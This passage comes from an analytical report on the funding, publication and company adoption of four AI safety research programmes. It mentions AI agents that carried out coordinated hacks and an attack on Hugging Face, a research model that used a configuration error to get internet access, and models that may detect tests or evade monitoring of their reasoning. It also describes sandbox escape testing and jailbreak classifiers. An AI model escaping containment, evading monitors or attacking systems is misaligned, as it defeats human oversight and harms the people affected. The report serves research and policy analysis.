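The programme produced useful tools, including a platform for repeatable tests and a collection of photographs for studying stickers that fool object detectors. DARPA's *GARD* also lists the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox among the results. But DARPA (2021) had explained that the toolbox began outside the programme and that the programme was helping to develop it further, so here too the funding followed existing work.

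DARPA's main customer was the military. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the agency passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office. As an example of the danger, an official described a sticker that makes a classifier mistake a tank for a school bus. The Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme's last budget year and nothing for the year after. The genealogy includes only that $10 million. This is probably far below the total, since Intel described its team's work alone as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort.

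Open Philanthropy was a smaller funder with a different aim. Around 2021 it began funding university research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety", as it said when announcing $330,000 for David Wagner at Berkeley. Ten such grants total about $3.1 million. The largest, $730,000 over three years, went to Ludwig Schmidt at the University of Washington, according to Open Philanthropy. Another supported Dimitris Tsipras at Stanford.

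These researchers were already working on adversarial robustness before they received safety grants. Schmidt and Tsipras had worked with Mądry on adversarial training in 2017, and Wagner had helped to break seven published defences in 2018. The money could encourage them to apply their skills to safety researchers' concerns, though the donor didn't insist on this. Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that in the early years Open Philanthropy gave its grantees substantial flexibility and funded many who disagreed about the risks.

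The connection with chatbots came later, and companies paid for the decisive part of it. Anthropic funded its constitutional classifiers, and the rewards offered to people who attacked them, to meet its own safety framework. Investors also saw a market, and the genealogy records $218.5 million in venture capital for four AI security companies, more than four times Goodfire's round. The largest, Protect AI, raised $108.5 million before Palo Alto Networks bought it for $634.5 million. These companies sell more than defences against adversarial inputs, so only part of the venture capital counts as funding for the programme. The investment still supports Critch's expectation that industry would pay for robustness without help from donors.

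Governments have also funded research in response to the same threat. The AI Security Institute set up a fund with grants of up to £200,000 per project, and one reason it gave was that attackers try to get past safeguards.

### Public money for proof

Formal verification has depended more on public agencies. The US National Science Foundation offered $20 million over two years through *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). The genealogy lists this as government money, but $5 million of it came from Open Philanthropy.

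Applicants had to state in plain English what safety meant for their whole system, list the assumptions about its surroundings and provide a way to check the result. Larger projects, with budgets of up to $1.5 million, also had to include an experiment on a real system. These requirements closely resemble those of formal verification, but NSF did not require proof. It thought guaranteeing safety for every possible input might be "difficult, if not impossible", and accepted rigorous analysis supported by experiments. NSF also mentioned interpretability as a way to find faults that outside testing would miss.

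NSF excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, so an engineer who wanted to protect a drone from a misleading sticker had to seek funding elsewhere, for instance from DARPA. Research to show that the drone could cope with a sudden gust was eligible.

NSF announced the first 11 projects, worth $10.9 million in total. Most concern self-driving cars, robots, power grids or other autonomous systems. Two deal with generative AI, including one that aims to verify and enforce limits on what such systems write. Much of the research that the programme labelled "safe" has little to do with large-scale harm from advanced AI, so the programme may have strengthened the connection more in name than in substance.

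ARIA's £59 million programme had a much closer link with large-scale risk, at least until the agency turned from proofs about AI systems to proofs about software. ARIA asked for working tools and demonstrations, and its *Funded projects* lists specialists in abstract mathematics as well as people who study how organisations might use the results. The genealogy records the whole budget as $74 million, more than 11 times the total for the ten interpretability grants. Despite this difference in funding, AI companies use interpretability in their audits and don't formally verify their largest models.

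The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may also fund work on formal methods. In September 2026 it advertised for a director of formal methods. According to Manifund, the advertisement was gone by November, which could mean that the foundation had filled the post or dropped the idea.

### A field with an endowment

Of the four programmes, only cooperative AI had dedicated funding almost from the beginning. The Cooperative AI Foundation had $15 million in backing, more than twice the total of the ten interpretability grants, and its first large grant went to basic theory.

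An endowment protects researchers from companies' changing needs, but it makes them depend on the judgement of a few people. Macroscopic, the Swiss organisation that provided the money, gave an estimated $30 million to AI safety in 2025 and, according to Manifund, finds most recipients itself. Cooperation between AI systems is one of its interests, along with preventing misuse and the welfare of AI systems.

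The danger of relying on one donor became clear in 2022. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange, gave $18.7 million to AI safety between February and August. The exchange collapsed in November, and some recipients had to return their grants. Cooperative AI is now less vulnerable to such a shock because Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA joined the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 funding call. This newer funding came after companies had begun to run agents in teams.

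### Which came first?

| Programme | Early growth | Main patrons | Main outside money | What the patrons wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 2017 to 2021 | AI companies, then investors | Grants from 2022, venture capital from 2025 | Results on the companies' own models, and a return |
| Adversarial robustness | 2013 to 2018 | DARPA and donors, then AI companies | 2019 to 2024 | General defences and tests from DARPA; few conditions from donors |
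| Formal verification of AI | 2017 to 2019 | NSF and ARIA | From 2023 | Evidence for a stated safety property; working tools |
| Cooperative AI | From 2020 | One endowed foundation | From 2021 | Basic theory, later realistic tests |

For three of the four programmes, researchers had produced the main early results before the large grants arrived, so outside funding did little to start those three. Funding also doesn't seem to have determined which programmes companies used. Formal verification and cooperative AI both received large commitments, but neither has become a normal part of how companies decide whether to release a model.

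Spending by AI companies matches the outcomes much better, but it is harder to interpret. A company that intends to use a method will pay for it, so its budget may reflect the connection rather than cause it. Anthropic's early spending on interpretability is an exception, because the company could not know that the research would help with audits. Its spending on classifiers looks more like a response to an existing need.

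### The $40 million call and after

Open Philanthropy deliberately tried to create connections with its 2025 call for proposals, *A Call for AI Safety Research*. The call invited both experts and people who had "barely thought about" the topics, and asked for only 300 words as a first step. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million in five months, on anything from computing costs to new research groups. It wanted work on topics it had chosen, a much tighter brief than it had given academics around 2021.

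It is hard to trace what the call achieved for each programme. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million in 2025, but that total covers far more than the call. Its public database is also incomplete. Manifund reports that the database omits a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million for Redwood Research. Either amount is many times larger than all the interpretability grants in the table above, so one missing entry could reverse a ranking of programmes by funding.

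The donor's next big call, Project Tailwind, launched in September 2026, is for founders of new organisations that would reduce catastrophic risks from AI. It offers $200,000 to $2 million to start and can go above $200 million for organisations ready to expand. A researcher with an idea for a better probe or a faster verifier would now have to propose an organisation built around it.

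## Do venues and co-authors join these fields?

Researchers can join AI safety without a safety grant by publishing where safety researchers read or by writing papers with them. Most people who wrote recent safety papers seem to have joined this way. Of 954 safety papers from the 2026 machine-learning conferences ICLR and ICML, only 150 had a known safety organisation or funder behind them. Interpretability and adversarial robustness fit easily into these conferences. Formal verification and cooperative AI also have their own conferences, which people who count safety papers mostly miss.

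### What each venue rewards

Mechanistic interpretability developed largely on websites. Anthropic's researchers moved from the journal *Distill* to their own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, where they publish long illustrated articles and short monthly updates. They can post early results there without waiting for conference review.

Work published this way is easy to overlook. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used Anthropic's Claude to pick out those on safety. The resulting database has nearly 4,000 papers. At first it had nothing from *Distill*, and it lacked two Transformer Circuits articles whose preprints almost nobody had cited.

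Companies also control what their staff publish. A former OpenAI employee told the online magazine Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. According to the magazine's article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, most of these staff members' comments were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right.

Many safety researchers post on LessWrong, an internet forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Critch published his ratings there, and Nanda published his list of theories of impact. A good argument can get detailed replies within days, mostly from people who already worry about advanced AI.

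The large machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, favour new methods with measurable results. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) examined papers from these and seven other conferences and found that 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics. Only about 1% studied people, and 0.4% audited a system. Adversarial robustness suits these conferences because a defence produces a simple score, the share of attacked pictures that a network still labels correctly. But a good score can be misleading. The defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 had all been through review at ICLR.

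Reviewers at security conferences such as USENIX Security care more about who the attacker is and whether the attack works on a real system. Gilmer and colleagues asked robustness researchers to meet much the same standard. SaTML, a newer conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, is small. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* counts 130 papers there up to 2025, compared with more than 15,000 at NeurIPS from 2020 to 2024.

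Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex at a conference on computer-aided verification, where reviewers value sound proofs and tools that work on hard problems. The annual contest for neural network verifiers has a similar emphasis, and a tool can win even if no company uses networks like those it is tested on.

Researchers who study groups of agents have their own conference, AAMAS, for game theory, algorithms and simulations. Supporters of cooperative AI tried to reach a wider audience through workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021, but most counts of conference papers leave out workshops.

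### Interpretability leads the count

The 2026 figures at the start of this section come from a classification of all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 onwards. A language model read each title and abstract and labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The yearly count rose from nine papers in 2019 (0.3% of those accepted) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), even though the 2026 count excludes NeurIPS.

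The model put each safety paper into one of 17 categories. Silva used similar categories for 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025, of which 2,182 counted as safety papers.

| Category | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva: ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
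| Safeguards | 199 (8.5%) | 124 (5.7%) |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 (1.9%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Formal verification | No category | No category |

Interpretability is the largest category in both columns, but its lead over adversarial robustness depends partly on how finely one divides the subject. A paper on a new jailbreak could be classed as robustness or as red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults. The two columns differ widely on the size of each of these categories, but their combined share of safety papers is almost the same, at 25.1% in the first column and 25.2% in the second. If safeguards are included too, papers on attacks and defences outnumber those on interpretability in the first column, by 783 to 657, but not in Silva's, where there are 673 against 761.

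Multi-agent safety is tiny by either count, and it covers only part of cooperative AI. A paper about training agents to share a fishery could easily be classified as general machine learning if it doesn't mention any danger from AI.

### Why the counts disagree about the early years

In the three-conference classification, adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability passed it in 2023. Silva found almost the opposite trend, with interpretability and understanding falling from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Meanwhile, a broad category that covers attacking, constraining and testing models, as well as alignment training, rose from 18% to 60%.

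Much of the conflict probably comes from Silva's rule for what counts as safety. Silva classed robustness work as safety if it concerned language models or agents, but as "reliability" if it concerned narrow image models. Interpretability work counted as safety even on toy models, as long as it gave general insight into how models work. Most robustness researchers still studied images in 2020, so the rule excluded most of their work but included much interpretability work.

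Suppose researchers publish 60 papers in one year on attacks against image classifiers, five on attacks against language models and 20 on what networks compute. If all 85 count as safety, robustness makes up 76% of the field and interpretability 24%. If the image papers count as reliability instead, the same research includes only 25 safety papers, and interpretability makes up 80% of them.

The choice of conferences may have added to the difference, because Silva included three on language processing, a field with its own tradition of interpretability research.

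The early figures also rest on very few papers. Silva's 55.9% is 19 papers out of 34, so moving three of them to another category would change the share by almost nine percentage points. The three-conference classification has only 105 safety papers for 2020 to 2022 combined. Interpretability's share later fell even though its output grew. Silva's 32.5% for 2025 is about 417 papers, about 22 times as many as in 2020, but safety research as a whole had grown 38-fold.

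Silva checked the labels with a second language model. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper for closer study in 98% of cases. They agreed on whether safety or ethics was one of a paper's main aims in 85% of cases, though much of that agreement could have arisen by chance. A person reviewed 34 of the disagreements and sided with the original model in 29. The totals are therefore good enough to show rapid growth, but differences of a few percentage points between categories mean little.

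Silva mainly wanted to find out whose harm the field studies. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its title or abstract. Silva had classified most research on social bias as ethics rather than safety, so the safety papers were likely to mention race less often. But even among papers on harmful and untrustworthy outputs, a category meant to include bias, none treated race as a substantial topic.

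### Where the missing papers went

These conferences may still receive work on formal verification, despite the lack of a category for it. Silva's scheme places verification under reliability, along with robustness for image models, while *Mind the Gap!* used a broader definition of safety that included both. Silva compared labels for 1,882 papers that *Mind the Gap!* had classed as safety, and classed only 27.3% of them as safety, 31.0% as reliability and 32.1% as general machine learning.

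The totals would change under other definitions of AI safety. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers only work on avoiding large-scale misuse or accidents. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety* includes any research on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few side effects, so a proof that a drone's controller is stable would count.

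Narrow definitions exclude even more papers on adversarial robustness. Nicholas Carlini, who helped break many published defences, kept a list of papers on adversarial examples. It had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. That is about 46 times the 298 robustness papers in the three-conference classification. The list is much broader, since it includes preprints that never reached a conference, but the gap still suggests that only a small part of robustness research counts as AI safety in such studies.

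### Which papers cite one another

Researchers can use citations to find related research without first choosing 17 categories. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that groups papers by their citations. They looked for groups on robustness, interpretability or reward learning (in which a system learns what people want from it) and kept eight, with 15,197 papers in all.

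The largest had 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples. Another had 781 papers, mostly on testing and verifying machine-learning systems but with some on adversarial examples. Verification researchers had therefore begun to share a literature with robustness researchers, who often study the same problem.

Neither field shared much literature with the people who wrote about AI safety as such. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* were in a separate group of 1,268 papers, which also included work on philosophy and futurism. Toner and Acharya judged only 41% of that group relevant to safety. Many researchers had worked on robustness for years without taking part in the discussion of catastrophic risk.

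The map is a useful baseline, but it predates ChatGPT. Toner and Acharya chose their three areas in advance and did not search for cooperation between agents. They left out a group of language-processing papers because only about 16% seemed relevant, although some of these papers studied how networks represent language. A later CSET study, *Who Cares About Trust*, found the terms "safety", "reliability" and "robustness" scattered widely across AI research, so no set of eight groups could have captured all of it.

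### Who writes with whom

*What holds AI safety together?*, by two doctoral students in social science, maps co-authorship across 200 well-known safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Each paper with *n* authors adds 1/√(*n* − 1) to the link between every pair of them. A paper with two authors adds 1 to their link, while a paper with 101 authors adds only 0.1 to each pair's link, since two people on such a long list may never have spoken.

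Chains of co-authors connected more than 95% of these people to one another. Fewer than 10% of all authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, but they made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who most often lay on the shortest chains between others. Most had changed jobs mid-career, often between a university and a company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but had weaker connections to the centre of the network than leading universities did. The students compared the field to a "trading zone", where institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing power but remain independent.

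This picture depends heavily on which papers the students chose. They started from landmark papers, followed prominent researchers and checked the result against reading lists. This method favours people who know one another. Commenters pointed out that MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, had contributed to about 185 papers. Its fellows may list the universities where they are studying, which would make universities look more central than they are.

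The three-conference classification shows a similar pattern for companies. Google DeepMind's staff helped write 107 safety papers but led only 42. Companies evidently join projects that others lead, but these counts don't show which of the four programmes benefit.

*Mind the Gap!* covers far more papers (6,442) but examines the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. It reports that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. After five steps from one co-author to the next, 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were shuffled at random.

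The same study's evidence that a few people connect the two camps is weaker than it looks. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration comes from the network as a whole rather than the divide. The two camps also overlap, as 51% of authors with at least two papers had published work with keywords from both fields.

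Neither network shows how often interpretability researchers co-author papers with researchers in robustness, verification or cooperation. *Mind the Gap!* would usually count all four fields as "safety", so it would not show any gaps between them.

Even a map of the four programmes could not show that co-authorship leads companies to use a method. A joint paper could follow from a professor persuading a company to try a technique, or from a company adopting the technique first and then looking for a professor who knows it. Dates of adoption would help to distinguish these cases, but none of the studies records them. Contact with researchers is also not enough to make a company rely on their method, since DeepMind employed a verification team for years without making formal proof a condition for releasing its models.

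### Is AI safety too insular?

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in late 2025, argues that safety researchers have built their own system of training, funding and publishing, and have lost outside scrutiny as a result. Many of them live in London or the San Francisco area, know one another socially and depend on the same donors. Transformer, which published the article, gets most of its own funding from one of these donors, Coefficient Giving.

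The article gives researchers' reasons for avoiding academic venues. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. David Krueger, co-author of ARCHES, had heard researchers say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or were too busy.

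Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore their conferences and rediscover their methods. AI companies later had success with linear probes, which language researchers had long used, so the complaint has some merit.

Readers of Transformer replied that the criticism was out of date. One wrote that most MATS fellows now publish at a main conference, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had worked hard to involve academics. Another doubted that universities would look less insular in a fair comparison. A third thought a fast-moving field needs a close community and that academic review would only slow it down.

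The conference figures mostly support the view that the field has opened up. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a tracked organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954, or about 16%, in 2026. The compilers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, which would change this very little. But people outside the usual organisations may publish on safety without influencing what those organisations do, and a classifier can't distinguish a newcomer's concern about large-scale harm from fashionable wording in an abstract. The figures also offer little evidence about the general public, whom Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes as excluded "by design".

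A more specific worry is that nobody independently checks the results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers and found that none cited a replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations.

A sample of ten papers can rule out only fairly high rates of citing an independent check. If 30% of all such papers cited one, the chance of finding none in a random sample of ten would be about 3% (0.7^10). If 10% did, it would be about 35%. Navaie also coded the papers alone, and uses the result to support a proposed code of conduct. The sample had two papers on mechanistic interpretability, one on robustness, and none on formal verification or cooperative AI. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is under way.

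The measure also misses later checks, because a new paper can seldom cite a replication of its own main result. For example, the attacks by Athalye and colleagues and the copy of Anthropic's faulty model that Sheshadri and colleagues built both came after the original papers.

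## Which programmes do AI companies and regulators rely on?

AI companies' own papers are an early indication of which programmes interested them. Delaney and colleagues found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 19 (24%) were on mechanistic interpretability and 10 (13%) were on robustness. Two (3%) were on safety by design, a category that includes formal proofs about AI systems, and none were on multi-agent safety.

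Safety frameworks and laws are better evidence of reliance than papers because they state what has to happen before a release. In late 2026 adversarial robustness was more firmly established in them than interpretability, although interpretability ranked higher in the publication count.

### The publication count

Delaney and colleagues treated a paper as a company's own if the company's website linked to it or if its first author worked there. They searched a large preprint archive for titles containing safety terms and put each relevant paper in the best-fitting of 11 categories. There were only 80 papers, so each one adds 1.25 percentage points to its category's share.

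Companies were doing more multi-agent work than the zero for multi-agent safety suggests. For example, the search missed the second version of DeepMind's Melting Pot tests because the title contains no safety term. DeepMind also had a team for game theory and multi-agent systems, though the team didn't describe its work as safety research.

Companies may also have done more work on robustness than they published, because a paper on a new defence can show attackers how to get round it. Interpretability papers carry little of this risk. Anthropic wrote about two-thirds of the interpretability papers, so the high figure for interpretability may reflect one company's interests more than the industry's. Safety by design also covers attempts to define agency mathematically and to model AI on the human brain, so even its two papers may not have involved proof.

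### Three incentives

To allow for unpublished work, Delaney and colleagues considered what companies stood to gain from each kind of research. They looked at how the research would affect a company's reputation and whether it would help the company meet regulations or make its products more useful.

Robustness does well on all three. Microsoft's reputation suffered when its Bing chatbot adopted an alter ego called Sydney and threatened users. Regulators may want strong evidence of reliability before anyone uses AI in surgery or driverless cars, and a company with a robust system can sell it for these uses. The main drawback is that a more cautious system sometimes performs worse on ordinary tasks.

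The incentives for interpretability are less direct. Few customers notice it, although impressive results help a company recruit researchers. Understanding models better could make them easier to improve, but nobody can predict which improvements would follow. Regulation could strengthen or weaken the incentive. If governments are going to require explanations of AI decisions anyway, a company that understands its models will have an advantage. But a company might also hold back on the research to avoid making such a requirement feasible.

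Safety by design offered companies little near-term benefit. It attracted less public attention, and Delaney and colleagues thought that demonstrably safe systems might at first be simpler and less capable than competing systems. Governments could not sensibly require a speculative method, though they might if it began to work.

AI companies have one strong incentive to work on multi-agent safety, because customers will want agents that can deal with other agents. Reputation and regulation provide much less incentive, because it is hard to assign blame for a failure that involves several companies' systems. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent runs on one company's model and a drug supplier's sales agent runs on another's. Each waits for the other to improve its offer, and the hospital runs out of a drug. A regulator who checks the records may find that each agent followed a reasonable strategy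 for its user, and so not know which developer to fine. Neither developer could be sure of preventing a repeat on its own. The developers could test their agents together, but cooperation between competitors can raise antitrust concerns.

Blame is easier to assign when all the agents belong to one company. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over hacks its agents carried out together. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of lacking proper safeguards and obstructing investigations.

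Delaney and colleagues expected safety by design, multi-agent safety and model organisms (models that researchers deliberately make faulty to study) to progress slowly unless governments, donors or academics supported them. They were largely right about safety by design. Work on model organisms progressed faster than they expected, and Anthropic built one for its auditing game within about a year. Companies have also begun to study groups of agents, now that they run teams of agents themselves. That fits the usefulness incentive, but little of this work has reached the companies' safety frameworks.

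### What the companies' frameworks require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. In a typical framework, the company names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. If a model has the capability, or comes close, the company must strengthen its safeguards and security before going ahead. All twelve frameworks include safeguards against misuse of a deployed model, and nine state conditions for halting a deployment.

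The safeguards require adversarial robustness because they have to withstand determined users. None of the nine common elements that METR found calls for examining a model's internals, proving a property or studying interactions between agents. This shows that interpretability, formal verification and cooperative AI are not standard, but an individual company could still use them.

METR also compared the threats each framework covers. Only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI listed misalignment or loss of control, the threats for which interpretability matters most. Google DeepMind's framework sets separate capability levels for misuse, automating machine-learning research and misalignment. None of the twelve frameworks covers failures that arise between agents with different owners.

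#### OpenAI

OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks. Under the older one, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must have safeguards in place even during development. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, reports the first model to reach the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore needed stronger safeguards to release the model, and *Path to Astra* includes a section on robustness against people who might misuse it for cyberattacks.

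Such conditions can delay a release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The report doesn't say which standard caused the delay, so we can't credit robustness research alone.

OpenAI may soon change the written conditions. In August 2026 it said it was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

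The newer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out how the company complies with Californian and European rules. It covers severe harm from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Severe harm includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI judges these risks using automated evaluations, attacks by human experts and, in some cases, outside tests. After a release, it uses classifiers, other automated detection and human review to find out whether it needs more safeguards. The chapter on assessing and reducing risk does not mention interpretability or formal proof, or discuss interactions between agents.

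That chapter nevertheless describes a situation in which OpenAI would probably need interpretability or something like it. In the second of three tiers for loss of control, a model can reliably avoid detection by many kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its written reasoning. In the third, monitoring can't reliably establish whether the model is evading human control. Good behaviour and innocent-looking reasoning would then be weak evidence of safety, so a company would need other evidence, such as the model's activations. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory and does not say what other evidence it would use.

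#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July and was still in force in December. It relies less on fixed conditions than many of the frameworks in METR's comparison. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks from its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the company describes the goals as "no hard commitments", although it says that missing them would reflect poorly on it.

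One of these goals concerned adversarial robustness. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* explains that the company already paid outsiders who found jailbreaks but wanted to prepare for more sophisticated attackers, including states. In February 2026 it set out to develop an internal method that would find weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all those outsiders combined. It built an automated system, compared its results with those of rewards programmes run between April and September, and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early. Missing the goal would not by itself have stopped a release, but a company that relies on classifiers needs this kind of research to know how easily attackers can beat them.

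Interpretability has a less certain role in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). One of the eight main claims in the report's argument about misaligned models is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe misalignment that affects their behaviour widely and that nobody has noticed. Four smaller claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adverse training, the training of the current models, and an alignment assessment. None of the four is stated more strongly than "unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them.

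Interpretability would contribute to the alignment assessment, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6. How much it can add to such an argument depends on the other evidence. Suppose that without an alignment assessment there is a 10% chance of hidden misalignment, or odds of 1 to 9. If a sound model is four times as likely to pass the assessment as a misaligned one, a pass changes the odds to 1 to 36, or a chance of about 2.7%. Without interpretability, a sound model might be only three times as likely to pass, and the odds after a pass would be 1 to 27, or a chance of about 3.6%. A company that was prepared to release the model at 2.7% might well do so at 3.6%.

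### What the laws add

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large AI developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, according to METR's excerpts, and the company chooses its own thresholds.

A law of this kind strengthens whatever companies have already adopted. A company that promises safeguards that withstand attack in its framework has a legal duty to keep that promise, but the law doesn't add formal verification if the framework leaves it out. The law may also make companies slower to commit to methods that are still unreliable. Companies can't yet find every hidden goal with interpretability, for example, so they have good reason to describe such work as research rather than promise to do it.

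Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to METR's excerpts from the code, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk based at least partly on what their models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The code also makes adversarial robustness a requirement, since safety measures must be robust enough under pressure from attackers, such as jailbreaking.

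The other programmes are optional under the code. Its examples of possible safety measures include techniques that give high-assurance quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, which would cover formal proof. Other examples are ways to make groups of AI agents safer, such as methods of identifying models and special communication protocols. The closest example to interpretability is greater transparency in a model's written reasoning. A company could leave out all of these and still comply if its other measures were adequate.

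Regulation has probably widened the range of risks that companies consider. The version of OpenAI's older framework that METR examined tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The newer framework adds harmful manipulation and loss of control, both of which the European code requires signatories to address. Interpretability researchers now have a better opportunity to contribute, because companies have to assess loss of control, which behavioural tests measure poorly.

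### OpenAI's safety cases

In aviation and nuclear power, companies write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough to operate. A safety case for an AI model could in principle draw on all four programmes. Developers could use proofs to verify the software around the model, attacks to test its safeguards, interpretability to look for hidden goals, and simulations to show how it behaves among other agents.

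OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should not continue any training run for the most advanced models that uses reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) without structured safety documents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can easily become as rigorous as those for aircraft, because more capable models behave in new and complex ways. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

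OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. It divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. According to EconoTimes, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments without live internet access and monitors everything they do. Before employees use a model, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, outside testers also examine the most capable models and their protections against misuse.

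OpenAI checks the isolated environments by having teams of models try to escape from them. This extends the methods of adversarial robustness from attacks on a model to attacks by one. Formal verification could also help with this task. OpenAI does not say that its environments are impossible to breach, and in September it had paused training after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. A proof about the software would have prevented this only if the specification had covered the faulty setting.

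The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had communicated with one another, so the attack was partly a problem for cooperative AI. OpenAI responded mainly with containment and monitoring, which can stop a group of agents even if no one understands why the group formed. This reduces the company's immediate need for research on cooperation.

Interpretability researchers have gained more direct access to one of the largest AI developers. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in November that four outside organisations would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. One is Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. The other three, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, are evaluation organisations. The arrangement is a pilot and does not make a release depend on Goodfire's findings.

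### Results of the withdrawal test

The table shows what would have to change without each programme's results.

| Programme | Main use in late 2026 | Effect of withdrawing its results | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Testing and strengthening safeguards | Companies could not show that they meet their own frameworks or the European code | Load-bearing |
| Interpretability | Audits of models; cheap probes in classifiers | Weaker arguments about hidden goals and costlier safeguards, but no release known to change | Adopted, but not load-bearing on its own |
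| Formal verification | An option under the European code | No framework, rule or release known to change | Peripheral |
| Cooperative AI | An option under the European code; a few tests in system cards | No framework, rule or release known to change | Peripheral |

The evidence that AI companies and regulators rely on a programme is strongest for adversarial robustness, because it comes from written conditions and no other method could do the job. They rely mainly on the field's methods of attack and its defences for chatbots. Company frameworks don't depend on computing how many photographs a network still labels correctly when each is altered by up to a distance ε.

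Interpretability is the hardest case. Companies have sometimes found substitutes for it. For example, Anthropic could replace the probe in its classifiers with a separate model, which would require about eight times as much computation. But no substitute is readily available for examining whether a model recognises tests without mentioning them. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limit of its argument the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. If models stop mentioning tests altogether, behavioural evidence will become even less useful, and safety arguments could come to depend on interpretability even if its methods have not improved.

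A single new requirement could change whether AI companies and regulators rely on formal verification or cooperative AI. A regulator might require proof that the software confining an agent blocks certain escape routes, or require developers to test their agents against those of other companies. Companies could meet either requirement without a complete theory of safe AI, but to meet the second they would have to give one another access to their systems.

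### Do companies adopt only what improves their products?

Critics can object that a company's use of a method shows only that the method was good for business. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear line between safety research and research that makes models more capable, and preference learning has served both purposes.

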